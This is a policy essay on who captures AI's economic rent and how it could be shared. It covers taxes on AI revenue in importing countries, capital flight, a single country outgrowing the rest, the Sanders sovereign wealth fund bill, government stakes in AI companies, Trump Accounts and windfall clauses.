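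If the owners live abroad, inequality at home is lower, at 0.54 without any tax, because the richest people are in another country. But the rent also leaves the country. Suppose the British branch of an American AI company earns £100 million and has costs of £60 million. If it pays its parent company a £40 million license fee for the model, it has no profit left for Britain to tax.

Britain could still tax the branch's revenue, as it has done since 2020 with a 2% digital services tax on some technology companies. It could also impose a withholding tax, which takes part of the license fee before the money leaves the country. Wossnig's results for an importing country are:

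| Policy | Revenue from taxes on companies, robots and AI, as a share of output | Foreigners' share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% tax on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI revenue tax together | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax does not capture the AI rent because it falls on machines that anyone can buy, and competition keeps the return on those machines low. A wealth tax does not capture it either, because the owners live abroad. The second column may matter more for power than the first. If the country does not tax the rent, the foreign owners spend it on buying the country's companies and end up with more than two thirds of its capital.

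Wossnig also argues against token taxes, but the simulation doesn't test them because it contains no tokens. He objects that a token count doesn't measure how much rent a company earns. That objection applies to a fixed charge per token, but much less to a percentage of token sales, which would work almost like a tax on AI revenue.

An AI company can't avoid the revenue tax by moving its servers, because the tax depends on where its customers are, but it can still record some of the revenue in a low-tax country. When Wossnig let the owners do this under high taxes on the rent, the importing country's revenue fell from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

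### How far to trust the simulation

The results depend on the size of the rent, which Wossnig assumed rather than measured. A rent of 13% of world output would be more than a hundred times the current combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about 0.1% of world output. Wossnig finds that if AI companies gained more pricing power as their models became essential, the rent could reach a quarter of output and foreigners could own 82% of the importing country's capital.

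The ownership figures are also based on the assumption that foreign owners use all their rent to buy the country's assets. If they spent it all on goods to take home instead, they would end up owning none of the country's capital, but its output would fall by more than a quarter because of lower investment. Foreign owners would probably do some of both.

Taxing the rent has a drawback too, because output falls by about a fifth if AI companies respond by offering less in the country. The simulation leaves out recessions and assumes that automation happens on a fixed schedule. Wossnig's ranking of the taxes is more reliable than his numbers, since it stayed the same when he varied the rent from 10% to 40% of the value added by cognitive work.

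### Why capital becomes easier to move

Even a country that owns AI may struggle to tax it if the owners can invest elsewhere. A factory is hard to move abroad, but its owner can build the next one there. If an investor has capital in two countries and one raises its taxes, she can leave her existing capital where it is and reinvest all her returns in the other country.

An investor with $100 billion in each of two countries might reinvest all her returns in the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade. With annual compounding, it would take eight to nine years. At a 100% return, she would earn $200 billion in the first year, leaving $300 billion in the low-tax country and $100 billion in the other. A government that overtaxed capital today would have years to notice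 and change course, but in a fast-growing automated economy it might have months.

Moving is even easier when equipment wears out quickly. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, an owner who stops replacing them has only about half the original value left after two years.

Companies today also need skilled workers, who can't all follow them to a tax haven. Under full automation, a robot factory could operate almost anywhere, so Trammell and Patel expect countries that compete for capital to tax it even less than they do now.

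Large countries can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked because Switzerland depended far more on the American economy than America did on Switzerland's. If a haven attracted enough automated factories, it might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. AI could make tax agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but Trammell and Patel call this a "tenuous hope".

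### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson considers a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country's output can't quickly produce more workers. After full automation, it could pay for more robots and AI, which would produce more output and pay for still more robots. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

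*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets the speed of growth. Suppose one country produces 60% of world output, the rest of the world produces 40%, and *k* is set so that their outputs initially grow by 6% and 4% a year. The leader's share rises to 69% after ten years and 86% after 15. Soon afterward the formula gives the leader infinite output, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then.

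The leading country must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

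Any country would find it expensive to stop trading with others. The United States, for example, would have to reproduce the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks a country might accept this expense if it expected its economy to double every year afterward, and it could also cut its ties gradually.

Davidson finds it harder to see how a leading country could stop others from copying its technology. Chinese developers have learned from American AI models, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to German factories, which would then build advanced robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. He thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

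A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, objects that spying and copying happen at human speed. If AI let a country advance much faster, whatever others copied would soon be obsolete, so even a small country with a long enough head start might outgrow the rest. But other countries could still attack it or cut off its supplies. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, and he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

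In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models the same question for the research organization RAND. In his simulations, an early lead in AI either fades as rivals copy the technology and invest, or grows until they can't catch up. A lead can become permanent even if AI doesn't speed up its own development, because wider use can produce data that improves the models, and profits can pay for more hardware. A country that has fallen behind gains much more from acting while the gap is small. These results assume that AI can fully replace human labor and that its owners can keep it under control.

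### What importing countries can do

Digital services taxes reach AI revenue most directly, but the United States considers them unfair to its companies. It investigated six countries' taxes between 2019 and 2021 and prepared tariffs of 25%, which it then suspended. In early 2025 the president ordered officials to renew the investigations. Wossnig reports that by June 2026 Canada had repealed its tax, India had dropped a similar one and Italy had agreed to reform its own. France wanted to raise its rate despite warnings of retaliation.

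These governments may have made a sensible choice for now. If Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue in a country equaled 0.1% of its output, a 10% tax on that revenue would raise only 0.01% of output, which is hardly worth a trade war. If the tax raised 3.7% of output, as in the simulation, a country whose exports to the United States equaled 2% of its output could be better off with the tax even if it lost all those exports. But by then, foreign AI owners might hold much of the country's capital and have more influence over its government.

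A global minimum tax would reduce the reward for moving profits. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum for large multinational companies. If a country taxes profits at 40%, moving $100 of profit to a haven with no tax saves $40, but a 15% minimum cuts the saving to $25. But it doesn't ensure that the tax goes to the country where the customers live. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing each company's worldwide profit among countries by a formula. A country with 3% of a company's sales could then tax 3% of its profit, wherever the company had recorded it. They warn that a formula based only on sales could put poor countries at a disadvantage.

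National computing capacity does little for tax revenue in Wossnig's simulation, because the rent goes to whoever owns the model. Such capacity would be far more valuable if Growiec and colleagues are right that nearly all income will eventually go to hardware. A country with its own data centers could also run open-weight models and avoid license fees. In the simulation, strong competition from these models reduces foreign ownership of the country's capital from 69% toward zero without a tax that would provoke the United States, but it also leaves no rent to tax. The country would still have to import chips and replace them every few years, which many poor countries could not afford.

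Countries can also buy shares in foreign AI companies and their suppliers. Trammell told Patel that poor countries should start now, through national investment funds or by helping citizens buy shares. A country that invests 2% of a constant national income every year for 20 years ends up with about two thirds of a year's income if the shares return 5% a year, but 3.7 years' income if they return 20%. Rapid growth abroad would therefore help countries that already owned shares in the companies behind it. Imas thinks buying such shares will be harder if a few private companies collect most of the gains, although Trammell guesses that investing across the whole economy will keep getting easier.

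The poorest countries have little to invest, so they would need help from richer ones. A shared international fund could hold AI shares for them. Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a global basic income, but they note how hard it is to get governments to send money abroad. The fund would also depend on the governments of the countries where the AI companies are based, which could tax its dividends or freeze its shares.

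## Giving the public a share of AI companies

Most countries would have to buy shares in AI companies, but the United States could accept shares as gifts from its own companies or require them to hand shares over. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making companies hand over shares, and OpenAI offered to give shares voluntarily. The two plans differ in how much the public would own and who would vote the shares.

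### How a share differs from a tax

A tax on profits raises nothing from an unprofitable company, while a share in that company gains value as soon as investors expect higher profits. OpenAI still loses money, but investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 5% stake would have been worth $62.5 billion at that price, up from $42.6 billion at the March valuation. The owner of a stake receives cash only when the company pays dividends or the owner sells.

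Shares can also lose value. If OpenAI's valuation fell by half, the public's stake would lose half its value, whereas a government that only taxed profits would lose expected revenue but no property. However, shares are harder for companies to avoid than taxes. A company can record its profits in a tax haven, but an owner of 5% of the parent company still has a claim on 5% of the whole group's earnings. Unlike taxes, shares may also carry voting rights.

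### The Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned collection of investments. Under the bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and its existing shareholders would then own half of the company.

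The bill covers developers of large models, makers of AI chips and robots, and owners of data centers. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Amazon would have to split its data centers from its online shop, and the shop could apparently no longer own part of Anthropic.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $1.2 trillion at the prices investors paid in November, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers, cloud businesses and other companies.

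Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. That would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per resident if all of it went to payments. At a more cautious 4%, the payment would be about $820. This is about 80 times what Casar's AI tax would raise per person at its starting rates, though it would not replace a salary.

The cash might be hard to find. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. Nvidia made an operating profit of about $78 billion in its latest quarter. If it paid out a full year of operating profit at that rate, the fund would receive about $155 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic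 have no profits to pay out. The first payments would probably be well below $1,000.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The Treasury would get half of every class of share, including any with extra votes, so founders who control their companies through such shares would lose their majority. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it could not pass one if all the private shareholders opposed it. The directors it chose could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, even at other shareholders' expense.

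Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill went to a committee the day Sanders introduced it and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### What OpenAI, Trump and Amodei have proposed

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggested a "Public Wealth Fund". According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, but OpenAI did not say who would finance it. OpenAI called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It received more than 400 responses by June and offered grants for further research.

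Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company and hoped other AI developers would do the same. The talks were at a very early stage. An annual payout of 4% of that stake's value would come to about $7 per resident.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. A speaker on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast mentioned other possible motives, such as winning government contracts or President Trump's friendship. A gift of 5% would also cost OpenAI's shareholders far less than a levy of 50%.

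Trump told reporters in June that a public stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He was discussing voluntary stakes, not a levy. The White House had published no details by July, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes. Trump had ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but only Congress can create one.

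In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he would consider a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. The government would pay for it by taxing AI companies or capital gains. He also mentions accounts that would give everyone some capital. His proposals on jobs and taxes do not include a government stake in AI companies.

Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, which overstates the company's position. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) includes such funds among ideas that the company does not necessarily endorse. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) lists them as possible responses to extreme unemployment, but says the company isn't ready to advocate any of the responses listed. Anthropic does support individual accounts now, and would let them be funded partly with shares in AI companies.

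### Accounts that individuals own

Universal basic capital gives people the assets themselves. The United States has started something similar with Trump Accounts, which invest in the stock market for children under 18. More than 70 million children have one, according to BOL News' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares as Trump accounts top 70 million*, because the Treasury enrolled 60 million of them automatically. The government adds $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 through 2028 if their parents request it.

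In November SpaceX, which has merged with Musk's AI company xAI, promised one share to every Trump Account that a family has activated. Musk promised to match it. Together the two shares were worth about $255, so the gift would cost about $18 billion if families activated all 70 million accounts. That is far too small to loosen Musk's control of SpaceX. Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts* reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown also plans to donate to the accounts.

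Early deposits have more time to grow. At 7% a year, $1,000 deposited at birth grows to about $3,400 by age 18, and at 20% it grows to about $26,600. But the accounts could widen the wealth gap between rich and poor children, because relatives and friends can add up to $5,000 a year. At 7%, a child whose family added the full amount every year would have about $173,000 at 18, about 50 times as much as a child with only the government's deposit. Larger public deposits for poor children would narrow the gap.

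An account belongs to its owner, so a later government could not cut it as easily as it could cut a yearly payment. But its owner can spend it. A young adult who sold her shares to make a down payment on a home would no longer have income from AI, and if many people did this, ownership would become concentrated again. A sovereign wealth fund avoids that problem because residents can't sell their part of it, but they have to trust the government to keep paying them.

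### Promises by companies and founders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that were extremely large compared with the world economy. Suppose the promise covered 20% of annual profits above 1% of world output (currently $1.1 trillion). A company that earned $2 trillion in a year would owe $180 billion, about $22 for every person on Earth. Nvidia, which earns roughly $310 billion a year before tax and interest, would owe nothing.

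Such a promise costs a company little while the company seems unlikely to earn that much, and it doesn't discourage ordinary investment. But ten companies that each earned $1 trillion would owe nothing under this version, even though together they would receive about 9% of world output. A company could also stay below the limit by spending its profits on more data centers. And a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to break its promise, unless it had signed a contract that courts could still enforce.

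Founders can give away their own shares instead. Anthropic's founders have pledged about a tenth of the company, worth roughly $110 billion at the offering price. A foundation could give away 4% of that, or $4.4 billion, each year. This money could help people in any country, but the founders choose who receives it, and they can keep the votes on their special share.

A foundation can also control an AI company. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation has a charitable mission, but the public doesn't elect the people who run it.

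### Oil funds and AI shares

Sanders compares his fund with those of Norway and Alaska. Norway takes most of the profit from its oil through taxes and its own stakes in oil fields. The government puts this money into a fund that buys small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. Norway's central bank manages the fund under rules from parliament and the finance ministry. One rule limits the fund to 10% of a company's voting shares. The fund is now worth more than $2 trillion. The government aims to spend about 3% of it in a normal year, or nearly $11,000 per Norwegian. The money goes to public services rather than individual payments.

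Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and minerals. Trustees appointed by the governor invest the money, and residents receive a yearly dividend, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Legislators divide the available money each year between the dividend and the state budget, and Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend must compete for funding with other spending. Payments from Sanders's fund would similarly depend on decisions by Congress.

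In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that both governments started with a resource they owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained it on humanity's books, art and code. This is a good reason for AI developers to pay the public something, but a weaker reason for the public to own half of a company that makes cooling equipment or chips.

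Norway also sells its oil and spreads the proceeds across many industries, whereas Sanders's fund would hold half of one industry and sell very little. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with earlier ones in canals, railways and internet companies, which ended in crashes. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would not have paid for its shares, but if they fell by half, the $820 payment would fall to $410. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing failing AI companies, but Congress could rescue them with other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if every voter's payment depended on them.

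Still, AI shares could be useful insurance for workers. Norway invests abroad partly so that its savings don't depend on oil. Most Americans depend on their wages, and AI companies would probably be worth the most if AI replaced a lot of workers. A bookkeeper who lost her job to AI would then get a larger payment from the fund when she needed it, so AI shares would protect her better than an ordinary mix of shares.

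### Whether investors would leave

Critics say the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, Columbia Gorge News reports. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the levy as unconstitutional.

Taking half of a company once does not necessarily make its next project unprofitable. If the company pays for a data center out of its profits, private shareholders bear half the cost and receive half the return. But investors who have lost half their shares may fear another levy, which would make them less willing to start new companies.

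The bill also applies to later share issues, although Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury the same number for free. Suppose the Treasury owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. If the data center is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The Treasury owns $55 billion of that, the new investors own $10 billion, and the earlier private shareholders own $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The earlier shareholders would break even only if the data center added $20 billion to the company's value.

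This is a serious flaw for an industry that needs so much outside money. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in March. The rule would prevent companies from shrinking the public's percentage, but the fund could protect that percentage by buying half of any new shares at the market price, which would discourage investment less. Companies might borrow instead of selling shares, but that would make them more fragile in a crash.

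Moving abroad would be difficult for existing companies. The bill would treat a company that moved its headquarters as American if its former shareholders still owned most of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. But this would not stop an entrepreneur from founding her next company in another country.

The government could avoid much of this trouble by buying shares or accepting them in exchange for public land or loans. It has already taken stakes in companies that produce chips and critical minerals, often as part of financing deals, and AI companies might accept similar terms. But the public would then have to pay for its shares, and officials might offer the best terms to their friends.

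### A regulator that owns shares

A government with a stake in OpenAI would make money when OpenAI released a successful model. If a safety review delayed a model and cut the company's value by 10%, the government would lose about $6 billion with a 5% stake and $62.5 billion with a 50% stake. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even small stakes would give the government a reason to help these companies grow.

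The government already has some interest in AI companies' success because it taxes their profits, so refusing shares would not remove the conflict of interest. But a large stake would strengthen it, and voters who received payments could see the share price fall after a regulator's decision. The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, warns that the fund might also have an incentive to protect established companies from new rivals.

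A fund that invested in the whole economy, as OpenAI suggested, would have less reason to favor one developer. If a careless release led to cyberattacks on banks and hospitals, the fund's other shares would lose value. Safety decisions should also belong to an agency with no role in the fund and no share in its returns.

### People in other countries

Sanders bases the public's claim on work by writers, artists and programmers, many of whom are not American, but his fund would pay only people in the United States. If it divided a 4% payout among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $34 a year. That would matter to a family in a very poor country, but few American voters would agree to give up their own $820 a year for it.

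Other governments can build their own stakes, but mostly much smaller ones. Britain started a £500 million fund for domestic AI startups in 2026, about £7 per resident. A windfall clause could include people abroad from the start, since companies would write it.

### Who would vote the public's shares

| Design | Who would receive income | Who would control the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | American residents | Private shareholders and seven commissioners |
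| A 5% government stake | Americans, if the government passes it on | Mostly the existing owners |
| Shares in individual accounts | Account holders | Mostly the existing owners, unless account holders get many votes |
| Windfall clause | Whoever the company or its contract names | The existing owners |
| Founder pledges | Charities and the people they help | The founders, if they keep their votes |

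Only Sanders's fund would take much control away from today's owners, and it would give that control to a very small group of commissioners. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. They would have to publish their votes and could not coordinate competing companies.

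These safeguards might not be enough, because Trump has dismissed members of other independent commissions who had similar protection. A president who controlled four commissioners could influence every large American AI company, including those that supply the army. Control of these companies would then have passed from several rival owners to one political leader.

Congress could divide the votes among more people. For example, it could give 1% of each company to each of the 50 states, whose governors and legislatures often belong to different parties. A president would find it much harder to control 50 separate funds than seven commissioners. Residents could also vote directly on a few major questions, such as whether a company may sell AI weapons. The states would sometimes disagree, and some would vote for any proposal that brought them a data center. But a company's founders would have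 to persuade many independent shareholders instead of one commission.
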